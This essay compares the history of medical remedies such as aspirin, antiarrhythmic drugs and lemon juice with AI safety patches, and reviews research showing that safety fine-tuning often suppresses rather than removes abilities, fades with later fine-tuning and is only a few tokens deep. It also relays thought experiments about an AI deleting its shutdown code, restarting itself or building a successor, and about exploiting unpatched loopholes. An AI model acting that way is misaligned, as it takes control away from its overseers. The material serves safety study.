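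Several bioethicists have used medicine's record to defend medical AI systems that nobody can explain, such as a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. They argue that we expect a structural engineer to explain why a bridge will stand because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter, including the loads, the materials and the ground. Doctors know much less about the causes they deal with. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for more than half a century, but how it works is still uncertain. On this view, it is odd to demand an explanation from a computer program when doctors can't explain how many of their own prescriptions work.

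The defenders add that trusting explanations has harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, believing this made recurrence less likely, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. Researchers hoped that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a large trial the people who took them had higher rates of cancer and death. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although their developers usually have a plausible account of how they should work. If a good trial is stronger evidence than a plausible mechanism, then choosing an explicable system over a more accurate one means missing more diagnoses for the sake of an explanation that may be false.

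Critics often respond by citing a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the score to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. Defenders reply that the prediction was accurate for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it for an untested decision. They want regulators to approve each system only for tasks on which researchers have measured its accuracy, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. This policy is sensible, but it requires somebody to notice that the second task differs from the first. In the pneumonia case, researchers noticed because a simpler model trained on the same records contained a readable rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death.

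*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against unexplained algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI. Most safety patches are closer to the autonomous algorithms, since no one reads every chatbot answer before the user does.

### Aspirin

In 1763 Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported that he had given powdered willow bark to about 50 people with fevers and that it had worked well. *From plant extract to molecular panacea* (Wood, 2015) recounts that Stone tried willow partly because it tasted bitter, like the South American bark that contains quinine, and partly because it grows in damp ground. He thought that damp caused fevers and that remedies grow near the causes of disease. The theory was poor, but willow does contain a chemical relative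 of aspirin. Some of the fevers would probably have passed anyway, and Stone had no untreated patients for comparison.

Chemists at the German company Bayer made a pure, stable form of aspirin in 1897, and the company began selling it in 1899. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane and his colleagues showed that aspirin works by blocking cyclooxygenases, enzymes the body needs to make prostaglandins, which are involved in pain, fever and inflammation. By then people had taken aspirin for 72 years without knowing this. They had good reason to take it, because every tablet contained the same molecule and a patient could tell within hours whether a headache had gone.

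Vane's discovery explained effects that had seemed unrelated. One form of the enzyme, COX-1, is active in the stomach lining, where aspirin can cause bleeding. Blood cells called platelets also use COX-1 to make a substance that promotes clotting, which is why low doses of aspirin help prevent heart attacks. The physician Lawrence Craven had already reported that aspirin might prevent heart attacks and strokes, according to *Advances in Our Understanding of “Resistance” to Antiplatelet Agents*, but large trials for these uses multiplied only after the mechanism was known.

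Drug designers later relied on the same knowledge and made a harmful mistake. A second form of the enzyme, COX-2, becomes active mainly in injured tissue, so a drug that blocked only COX-2 should have relieved pain without harming the stomach. Companies made such drugs but withdrew most of them because they caused heart attacks and strokes. According to Wood, the likely reason is that the lining of blood vessels seems to use COX-2 to make a substance that prevents clots, while platelets keep making their clotting agent with COX-1. The designers were right about what the drugs blocked and why this would relieve pain, but they had not allowed for what else COX-2 does. A developer who can name the internal feature of a model that a patch suppresses may likewise not know what else that feature does.

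### The CAST trial

After a heart attack, damaged muscle often produces extra beats, in which the heart contracts before it has filled. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes unless someone stops it. Doctors knew that patients with many extra beats died more often and that drugs such as flecainide and encainide suppressed the beats, so the drugs seemed likely to save lives.

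The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987 to test this. It enrolled people who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. After checking that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, the investigators randomly assigned 755 patients to keep taking encainide or flecainide and 743 to take a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months, because the drugs were raising the risk of death. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the risk rose 2.5-fold for death from any cause and 3.6-fold for death from a disturbed rhythm. The full count, published in 1991, was 63 deaths on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated, which a doctor with 20 such patients could easily have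 attributed to the disease.

The drugs had suppressed the extra heartbeats in every patient who entered the comparison, but the beats were only a stand-in for survival. Safety patches face the same problem whenever developers measure something easier to count than harm. A patch that increases refusals on a list of dangerous requests might still fail to hinder people who want to do damage, for instance if they spread a request over several innocent-looking questions.

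The philosopher Jeremy Howick treats CAST as a standard example of why doctors should prefer statistical evidence to reasoning about mechanisms. Bennett Holman disagrees. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that Holman looks at the commercial interests behind the drugs and finds massive sponsorship bias, so he doesn't think the case shows that mechanistic evidence is inherently inferior. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to dangerous rhythms, particularly in people with heart disease. The rationale for the drugs omitted these data, so CAST counts most clearly against trusting a one-sided mechanistic story that nobody has tested on the outcome that matters.

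### Scurvy

Scurvy killed more sailors on long voyages than almost anything else. In May 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, took twelve sailors with scurvy, kept them in the same quarters on the same diet, and gave each pair a different remedy: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a paste of garlic and other ingredients, or two oranges and a lemon a day. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the men eating it was fit for duty. This is Lind's own account, but Sutton (2003), in *Putrid gums and 'Dead Men's Cloaths'*, found that the ship's muster roll recorded almost no sickness until the *Salisbury* returned to Plymouth.

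*A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy* (Hemilä, 2022) shows from Lind's treatise that he blamed scurvy on damp air, not a lack of fruit. He had tested fresh fruit, but he also recommended boiling fruit juice down to a syrup that he said would keep for years, assuming the difference didn't matter. Fruit cures scurvy because it contains vitamin C, which heat and storage destroy. In *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*, Hughes made the syrup by Lind's method and found that it lost half its vitamin C in the making and 87% after 28 days.

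Captain James Cook lost no men to scurvy on his voyage of 1772–75, but he used fresh vegetables, sauerkraut, malt and citrus syrup together, so his success did not show which of them worked. Hemilä argues that this success delayed the discovery of the real cure. OpenAI created the same difficulty on a small scale when it changed the reward and the training data together to get rid of goblins in its models' output.

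The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice in 1795. Chick reports in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* that the naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 patients with scurvy in 1780 and two from 1806 to 1810. Other things had also changed, so this is weaker evidence than a trial, but the juice clearly worked.

Nobody knew which ingredient in lemon juice cured scurvy. In 1800 the naval physician Thomas Trotter announced that crystals of pure citric acid cured it as well as fresh fruit did, though citric acid contains no vitamin C. *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* quotes a ship's surgeon who said that his patients on the crystals had gone back to duty while milder cases on ordinary lemon juice remained ill. The surgeon had compared two groups, but he hadn't assigned patients to them at random.

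In about 1860 the Admiralty replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Sailors had long called both juices "lime juice", so the remedy kept its name. Limes are just as sour as lemons, so anyone who thought the acid prevented scurvy had no reason to object. But *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) reports that in animal tests fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as potent as lemon juice, and preserved lime juice was useless.

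The change went unnoticed for some 15 years. Scurvy can take four to eight months to appear in people on a poor diet, and voyages had become shorter, so most crews were never at sea long enough to test the juice. Then in 1875 an Arctic expedition under George Nares took lime juice and suffered badly from scurvy in its first winter. An expedition supplied with lemon juice in 1850 had stayed largely free of the disease for two years. An official inquiry into the Nares expedition reached no satisfactory conclusion.

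Many doctors decided that the juice had never worked. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an article in the medical press, favoured the theory that scurvy was poisoning by tainted food. Its main evidence was an experiment in which monkeys fed meat from a freshly opened tin stayed well, while those fed meat from a tin left open for days became ill. The monkeys that also received an apple or a banana each day became less ill, which should have led the experimenters to consider whether fruit helped. The British Antarctic expeditions of 1901 and 1910 chose their provisions based on this theory.

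Scientists found the fault in the limes before anyone had isolated vitamin C, so the navy didn't need to know about the vitamin to find it. In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich, showed that guinea pigs develop scurvy on a diet of grain. Chick and her colleagues then used guinea pigs and monkeys to compare the juices. Chemists isolated vitamin C only in 1928, and showed in 1932 that it cured scurvy. Researchers exposed the limes with a potency test they could run on each version of the remedy, together with the idea that food contains something that prevents scurvy. The Admiralty had neither the test nor the idea, though the two together are much less than a full explanation.

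### Batch normalisation

Machine learning has its own widely used remedy with a disputed explanation. A deep neural network passes numbers through many layers, and before 2015 networks with many layers were often slow or difficult to train. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy proposed adding a step called batch normalisation. During training, a network processes examples in groups, or batches. For each feature that a layer computes, the step subtracts the batch's mean, μ, and divides by its standard deviation, σ:

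x̂ = (x − μ)/σ

The network can then learn to rescale and shift the result. Networks with this step trained faster, and developers soon used it almost everywhere in image recognition.

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the benefit of batch normalisation to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". When training adjusts the early layers, the distribution of the inputs to the later layers changes, so the later layers have to keep adapting. Normalisation was supposed to keep that distribution steadier. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar and colleagues tested this explanation by adding random noise after the normalisation step. The distribution of the noise changed throughout training, so the inputs to the later layers shifted again. The networks still trained about as well as those with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than those with none. They found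 no link between the gain in performance and any reduction in the shift.

They proposed instead that batch normalisation smooths the "loss landscape", or how a network's error varies as its weights change. On a smoother landscape, a small change in the weights changes the error more predictably, so training can safely take larger steps. They proved that, under certain conditions, batch normalisation improves two measures of smoothness, and they found that several other kinds of normalisation have a similar or stronger effect.

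Other researchers offered different accounts. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the benefit to separating a weight vector's length from its direction, which lets training adjust the two independently. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes work on residual networks, which contain shortcuts around their layers. In these networks, batch normalization seems to make early training rely on the shorter paths. The accounts are partly compatible, and none has won general acceptance. Few specialists now defend the original explanation as the main one. Most large language models use related methods that normalise each example separately.

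The dispute did little harm because developers could check the benefit each time they used the method. If batch normalisation didn't help a particular network, they saw slower training or lower accuracy on held-out images, and lost some computing time. They could also see one of its limits from the procedure, without knowing why it speeds up training. In use, a network often receives one example at a time, so it normalises with averages stored during training. If a hospital buys a scanner that produces darker images, those averages may no longer fit.

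### Which conditions hold for a patch?

These remedies were reliable for reasons that had little to do with explanation. The best evidence came from comparing treated and untreated cases, preferably assigned at random. Developers can make this comparison by switching a patch on and off. Where the failure is mild enough, they can also randomly assign real conversations to patched and unpatched versions. They still have to measure the harm itself where they can, as CAST measured deaths.

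Past experience with a remedy is a useful guide to its future effects only if the people treated stay much the same. Human biology hardly changed between 1899 and 1971, so each year of experience with aspirin was evidence about the next. A chatbot's users change much faster, and some of them try to defeat its patches. Antibiotics are therefore a closer medical comparison, because bacteria evolve resistance to drugs that once killed them. Users have no reason to defeat a patch for a harmless verbal habit, such as mentioning goblins, so past results for such a patch should stay reliable for longer.

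The remedy also has to stay the same, and patches do badly here because developers keep replacing the underlying model. Even if a developer copies an instruction word for word to the new model, the patch has changed, because the instruction works only through the model's weights, which are new. When a company also keeps the old name for a changed model, as Xiaomi did, its customers can't tell from the name that anything has changed, like the sailors who went on drinking "lime juice".

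Finally, remedies have to be monitored after release. In the 1980s American health authorities warned against giving aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox, because doctors had linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare disease of the liver and brain. This was more than 80 years after the drug went on sale and about ten years after Vane had explained how it works. AI companies have better records than the Admiralty had, because they can store conversations, and OpenAI used these to find its goblins. But a person who gets instructions for a weapon from a model is unlikely to report it. And if a failure takes months to appear, the company may already have replaced the model, which makes the cause harder to trace.

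A developer can run a good comparison to test a patch, but if the model changes every few months, the result soon goes out of date. The developer has to repeat the comparison for each new model, just as the navy should have tested each new supply of juice.

### Carrying evidence to a new model

Some philosophers think that repeating tests isn't enough, because no one can test every situation in which people will use a remedy. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that we normally need evidence of a mechanism, as well as evidence that a treatment makes a difference, to establish that it causes recovery. Nancy Cartwright's argument applies more directly to patches. A trial shows that a treatment worked for the people in it, but to conclude that it will work elsewhere, we also need reason to think that the other conditions it depended on are present there. Lemon juice worked on ships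 partly because the navy's way of preserving it left enough of the vitamin intact, and nobody knew that the remedy depended on this.

The aftermath of CAST shows how hard it is to tell where else a result applies without knowing the mechanism behind it, even when the result is a warning. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that guidelines extended the warning to related drugs and to other forms of heart disease, such as thickened heart muscle, without relevant data. As a result, doctors turned to other drugs that were also toxic. The review attributes the extra deaths in CAST to scars and poor blood supply in the patients' hearts. If that is right, people without such damage may not share the risk.

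*Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a comparison of 236 flecainide patients, whose rhythm disturbances began outside the heart's main pumping chambers, with 154 patients from a clinic at Duke University. Survival over six years didn't differ significantly, and the article concludes that CAST's result doesn't apply to such patients. But the groups were small and patients weren't randomly assigned to them, so the comparison can't rule out a moderate increase in deaths. The mechanism was a good reason to study these patients separately, but the study was still necessary.

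Relying on mechanisms also raises a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To apply a result to a new population, we need to know that the mechanism works the same way there, but if we could study that population closely enough to know this, we might not need to extrapolate at all. Developers can often avoid this problem with AI models, because retesting a patch on a new model takes hours, while a new drug trial takes years. For failures that developers can provoke safely and easily, this favours the view that explanation is unnecessary.

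The case for trusting unexplained patches is much weaker for failures that developers can't provoke, such as an attack that nobody has invented yet or behaviour that appears only when a model has real power to do damage. Developers have to infer what a patch will do in those situations from what it has done in others. To support that inference, they need to know what the patch changed inside the model and whether the same change would still matter in the new situation.

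## What does safety training change inside a model?

Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes, and it then refuses every such request in a test. The training may have destroyed the model's ability to write the recipes, or it may only have stopped the model from using an ability that is still in the weights. The test result would be the same in either case. The difference matters because further training could quickly restore a suppressed ability, while the model would have to relearn a destroyed one from scratch.

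Many researchers suspect that safety fine-tuning mostly suppresses abilities a model learned in pretraining. It would add a thin layer of control over those abilities and leave them largely intact.

### Small models with known abilities

Nobody has a full list of what a large language model can do, so it is hard to show that an ability is gone. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, avoided this problem by using small models whose abilities they had chosen. In their main experiment, they trained models to count how often a given letter appears in a string. In one version, the letter was nearly always "a". They then fine-tuned the models to count "b" instead, often using strings that contained exactly one more "b" than "a". On those strings, a model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding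 one.

Models with little earlier practice at counting "b" took this shortcut, and did well on new strings only if the same pattern held. To find what fine-tuning had changed, the researchers deleted neurons, the individual units of the network. Deleting 5 to 15 of them restored a model's ability to count "a" and made it worse at its new task. They called the deleted part a "wrapper". They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the fine-tuned models' intermediate values, and it could usually recover the number of "a"s. The researchers used several methods because each can mislead when used alone.

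The results depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually fine-tune at a much lower rate than in pretraining, and Jain and colleagues tried a tenth and a hundredth of the pretraining rate. The old ability survived most clearly at a hundredth. At a tenth, fine-tuning sometimes changed the old computation, so their evidence for wrappers applies mainly to fine-tuning at low learning rates.

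The researchers also tested models that write simple children's stories. They trained the models to include plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop. One method reduced twists to 12% of stories, the same rate as in a model that had never been trained on stories with twists, so a test of their stories would have rated the two models as equal. The researchers then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the model with suppressed twists included them in 56% of its stories and the other model in 31%. The figures are noisy, but in all six versions of the experiment the model with suppressed twists included them more often at both 30 and 300 steps.

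### Toxicity after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same effect in GPT-2 medium, a small language model from 2019 that had learned to write from ordinary text. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, x, that represents the text so far. Part of the layer then adds a weighted sum of stored vectors to x:

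added to x = Σ σ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

Each vector vᵢ makes certain words more likely, but only when x points in roughly the same direction as its partner kᵢ. Otherwise, the function σ gives a value close to zero. Lee and colleagues trained a probe on more than 560,000 online comments, labelled as toxic or not, and searched for the stored vectors that most resembled it. Several of these promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting the probe's direction from the model's last layer cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, which is evidence that such directions help cause the toxic output.

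The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations, making the preferred one in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but no part of the model had changed much, including the toxic vectors. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had combined to move x away from the regions that trigger the toxic vectors. Lee and colleagues confirmed this account by restoring the toxicity, and other researchers have removed safety training from larger models on purpose.

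Both studies found that the old ability survived, but what suppressed it differed. In Jain and colleagues' models it was a few neurons, while in GPT-2 it was a slight shift spread across many layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour, but they did not test this. If protection is spread this thinly, a developer can't preserve it by freezing one component during later training. Neither study shows how much a modern model keeps of a more complicated ability, such as planning a cyberattack, which may take a much larger change to suppress than insults do.

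### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training can also be thin in the sense that it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model produces one at a time. Qi and colleagues compared the pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained versions. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama model began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

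The researchers then made the pretrained models start their replies with a refusal. The pretrained Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a forced opening, and to 2.1% when its reply had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The pretrained models already tended to continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training could achieve most of its effect just by making the opening words more likely.

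To check whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each request and went through it token by token. At each position k, both versions of a model give a probability for every possible next token w. The researchers measured how far the two sets of probabilities differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Dₖ = Σ P(w) log[P(w)/Q(w)]

Here P is the safety-trained model's probability for w and Q is the pretrained model's, both given the request and the answer up to position k. If Dₖ is zero, safety training has changed nothing at that position. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. In a related test, the safety-trained models became more likely to continue a harmful answer as more of it was supplied, with the rate rising from near zero to over 50%.

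Qi and colleagues attribute this to how models are trained. In fine-tuning, the model imitates refusals written by people, and people don't naturally write half of a dangerous answer before refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so training has little there to penalise. Neither method rewards a model for being able to stop partway through.

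They therefore added training examples that start as harmful answers and then turn into refusals. This made the differences between the safety-trained model and the pretrained one extend further into a harmful answer, and it often made the safety-trained model harder to manipulate. They also designed a form of fine-tuning that limits changes to the opening tokens, which helped safety behaviour survive later training. Both results support their account, since each method targets the weakness they had identified.

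*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that trains in stages, and measures how strongly each suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. So the standard method has some effect beyond the opening of a reply, and training in stages can increase that effect considerably.

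Safety training may also have a deeper effect inside a model than its shallow effect on the output suggests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal values distinguish a harmful reply from a harmless one more clearly as the reply gets longer. The distinction is hard to detect in the values at the reply's own words, but it becomes clear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and probe the values there. The model apparently contains the information it would need to stop, but its next words don't reflect it.

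### What harmless fine-tuning does

Companies often fine-tune a general model for tasks such as summarising calls or answering questions about products. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how this affects safety in two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each on about 14,600 ordinary questions and answers from one of two public collections, leaving out anything about safety. They then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. In every case, the fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of them than the original did.

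The new content or the process of adjusting the weights could have caused the loss. To separate the two, Fraser and colleagues had the Llama model answer the same questions and fine-tuned it on its own answers. This did much less damage, so the new content seems to have caused most of the loss, even though that content was harmless.

They also repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance events in training such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the models from two of these runs fulfilled 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests, a gap partly due to chance in how the models choose their words. A developer who tested a safety patch by comparing one patched model with one unpatched model could easily mistake a difference this large for the effect of the patch.

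Three of the same researchers later found a more basic problem with such measurements, which can count a loss of ability as a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them with 1,840 unsafe prompts. Two of the datasets train a model to give very short answers, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. After training on these, some models answered the unsafe prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard, the model used to judge the answers, classed many of these as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help.

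Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should measure whether a fine-tuned model performs its new task and still writes coherently, and should choose training settings to suit the task. This approach also affects which version of a model they test. Harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell, while accuracy on the task was usually highest at the end, when a company would be most likely to stop training. By then, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter model was safer, and only Llama-3.2-1B was more harmful on average.

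Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models on full answers to general questions, so incoherent answers can't easily explain all of their results. They also measured the toxicity of the hate speech that the models agreed to write. Mistral's became more toxic with fine-tuning, while Llama's hardly did, even though Llama fulfilled more requests than before. Fine-tuning can clearly damage safety behaviour, but the percentage of fulfilled requests alone is a poor measure of how much harm follows.

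Laboratory studies also don't show how much safety is lost in the models people share. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested publicly available models with 12,538 prompts on safety, cyber misuse, unnecessary refusals and general ability. Eight models from the Llama-3.2-1B family scored, on average, 4.9 points lower on safety than the official safety-trained version. But one of the eight was the original pretrained model, which had never received that safety training, and without it the average loss is about 3.1 points. One of the remaining models scored 6.2 points higher on safety than the official version, and a second family, based on Qwen3-1.7B, showed no average loss of safety.

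### Why the protection fades

If safety training only suppresses an ability, later training could remove that suppression. But this doesn't explain why training on harmless examples would have this effect.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how a model's weights changed during harmless fine-tuning. They trained a separate copy on harmful examples and subtracted the original weights from the copy's to get a "danger direction". Then they measured how far Qwen3-8B's weights moved in this direction as they fine-tuned it on 5,000 harmless examples. The weights moved fast at first, but the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score dropped below 1 later, after the movement had slowed.

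They compare this to a model leaving a basin in which it could drift without losing much safety. If they are right, a developer who checks the model halfway through fine-tuning may get a reassuring result shortly before its safety collapses. Deliberately moving a model's weights along the danger direction also made it less safe, so the direction's link to safety is not just a coincidence. But the measurement doesn't explain why harmless examples push the weights that way. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, using different data and a different measure of safety, and saw no lasting decline. So the collapse is not inevitable, but nobody has established which difference between the studies prevented it.

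Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that a model learns formulaic refusals as an isolated habit, with little connection to the meaning of the request, and that later training easily overwrites them. They gave two safety-trained models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening appeared in about 1% of replies to the harmless instructions but in over 20% of replies to the harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information".

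If this account is right, a model should learn a fixed refusal much as it learns any other fixed sentence. The researchers trained one model to answer harmful requests with a standard refusal and another to answer them with an unrelated sentence. Both learned their sentence almost perfectly within about 100 steps and also used it for harmful requests they had not seen in training. Training on replies that addressed the particular request changed the weights much less. The researchers acknowledge that the size of these changes doesn't show whether the length of the replies, their connection to the request or their similarity to the model's normal writing matters most.

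They then trained models on replies that explain what is harmful about each request. In one comparison, using Mistral-7B, this reduced harmful replies to 10.5%, but further fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate to 70.1%, compared with 73.2% for the best of the more conventional replies. In two other comparisons, with different models and training data, the advantage over the best conventional replies was about 1 point and 8 points. Mistral-7B lost most of its protection even without formulaic refusals in its training, so those refusals are at most one cause of the loss.

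Other researchers have proposed that safety depends on a small fraction of the weights, that the large quantity of pretraining data makes a model tend to revert to its earlier behaviour, or that fine-tuning does more damage when its data resemble the safety training data. Several of these accounts could be true together. A developer can't yet use any of them to predict reliably whether a particular fine-tuning job is safe, and has to test the resulting model.

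### Restoring safety afterwards

Some companies fine-tune a model on data that a customer uploads, then sell the customer access to the result. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) developed a small set of additional weights, which they call a safety patch, to protect such models. They repeatedly damage a model a little with a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples, then train the patch to restore refusals without affecting ordinary tasks. Because the patch has to work at every stage of the damage, it should also work on customers' models that have been damaged to different degrees. A company trains the patch once for each base model and adds the same weights to every customer's version.

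Li and colleagues tested two models after fine-tuning them on harmful data or a mixture of harmful and ordinary data. The models replied safely to 1–20% of dangerous requests without a patch and 94–100% with it. The patch changed accuracy on the customers' tasks by at most 1.7 percentage points. The dangerous requests came from a separate benchmark not used to train the patch, which is good evidence that the patch works beyond its training examples. The steady accuracy also makes it unlikely that the patched models scored well on safety just by producing incoherent text.

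The evidence that the patch works is much stronger than the explanation of why it works. Li and colleagues "hypothesize" that their training method produces changes that barely interfere with other tasks, and "conjecture" that the patch works by overpowering the harmful change to the weights. If the second idea is correct, a large enough harmful change should overpower the patch, and a company could use that limit to decide when to stop relying on it. Researchers could test this by increasing the harmful change step by step and checking whether the patch fails where the explanation predicts. Until someone does so, the company knows only that the patch works for the kinds of fine-tuning in the tests.

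Han and Takahashi's own patch requires no training. They compute a direction associated with safe replies from a safety-trained model's internal values, and add it to the weights of fine-tuned models from the same family. The patch raised the safety score of their Llama models by about 8.5 points, although fine-tuning had lowered it by only 4.9. It also raised the score of the Qwen models, which on average had lost no safety. So the patch makes models more cautious in general, rather than simply restoring what fine-tuning removed. It also increased unnecessary refusals and reduced general ability, more so in the Qwen family. Han and Takahashi report these side effects and compare six ways of computing the direction, which is useful to anyone choosing a patch but doesn't explain why one direction works better than another.

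### Leaving the knowledge out

If fine-tuning leaves dangerous abilities in place, developers could try to prevent a model from acquiring them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of several models. One of their filters sends any document containing at least two terms from a list to a small classifier, which determines whether to discard it. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and skip the classifier, so filtering adds less than 1% to the computation used in training. A stricter version discards every document with at least two of the terms, about 8% of the pretraining data.

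The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the models were then trained on text about that biology, the filtered models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only by later safety training.

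Jain and colleagues had shown the same effect on a small scale with story-writing models. The model that had never seen plot twists took longer to learn them than models that had learned and then suppressed them. Filtering is also easier to explain than most safety patches. The model lacks the knowledge because it never read the documents, so it has to be taught from the beginning. This explanation predicts that the model will learn the material slowly, which O'Brien and colleagues' experiment could have disproved.

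The explanation also implies that filtering won't help when somebody supplies the dangerous information, for instance through a search tool, because a model can use information it hasn't memorised. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did so. Adding a method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful text helped, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the information.

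The researchers also used small models and stopped training once the unfiltered version could answer half of the multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology. A more capable model might work out some of the missing information from the general biology that a filter leaves in. Habits are also harder to filter out than facts. A developer can list terms that identify documents about dangerous viruses, but no such list would remove every example of flattery from the training data. Because filtering has to happen before pretraining, a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a finished model must either train a new model or patch the existing one.

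## Do repairs reach beyond the failures that prompted them?

Developers usually patch a finished model to fix known failures, but a patch is much more useful if it also prevents related failures that haven't been discovered. Some AI safety researchers have argued for years that patches will rarely do this in capable systems, because blocking one way to reach a goal leaves others open. Recent experiments with language models give that argument mixed support.

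### The nearest unblocked strategy

Penalising one harmful option can lead a system to choose a similar one, a problem the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". For example, suppose a system scores every available option and takes the highest. A harmful option scores 10, a harmful variant of it scores 9.8, and the option its developers want scores 6. If the developers subtract 5 points from the first option, the system takes the variant instead. A larger penalty on the first option would have the same result. To make the system choose the option they want, the developers have to penalise every harmful option that scores above 6, including those they haven't thought of.

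Suppose that twenty harmful options score above 6, and that the developers have an independent 95% chance of covering each one. Their chance of covering all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A system that searches all twenty will find a gap about 64% of the time, while a system that picks one at random will find a gap only 5% of the time. Patches that prevent most accidental failures can therefore still fail against a system that searches for gaps.

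Yudkowsky's argument has three premises. The system must search for whatever scores well, so that it finds a substitute when developers block its first choice. There must be too many substitutes for anyone to list. The score must also differ from what the developers value, or the next-best option would be harmless. A programmer can check every square in noughts and crosses, and the rules of chess define winning exactly, so neither game leads to an endless series of patches.

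By the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's account, changes to the rules of a naval wargame created more loopholes than they closed. In the early 1980s Lenat used a program called Eurisko to design fleets for the game, which required players to keep some ships out of the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's suggestions led him to use warships as tenders and swap them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers made swapping slower from 1982. One of the loopholes created by the rule changes was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't make the whole fleet less agile.

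### Patch resistance

Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an article in an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped to write, calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple fixes only make it reappear somewhere else. One reason is that some steps, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. If developers write a shutdown function, a system that can change its own code may delete it. If they penalise the deletion, the system may restart itself after shutting down. If they penalise that too, it may build a second system beforehand to carry on its work.

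The other reason is that human values are too complicated for a short rule to capture. Developers who want a system to make people happy might ask it to produce smiles, and it proposes pinning people's lips into position. They redefine the goal as the brain states that usually cause smiling, and it proposes heroin. They rule out artificial drugs, and it proposes altering people's genes so that their brains make opiates.

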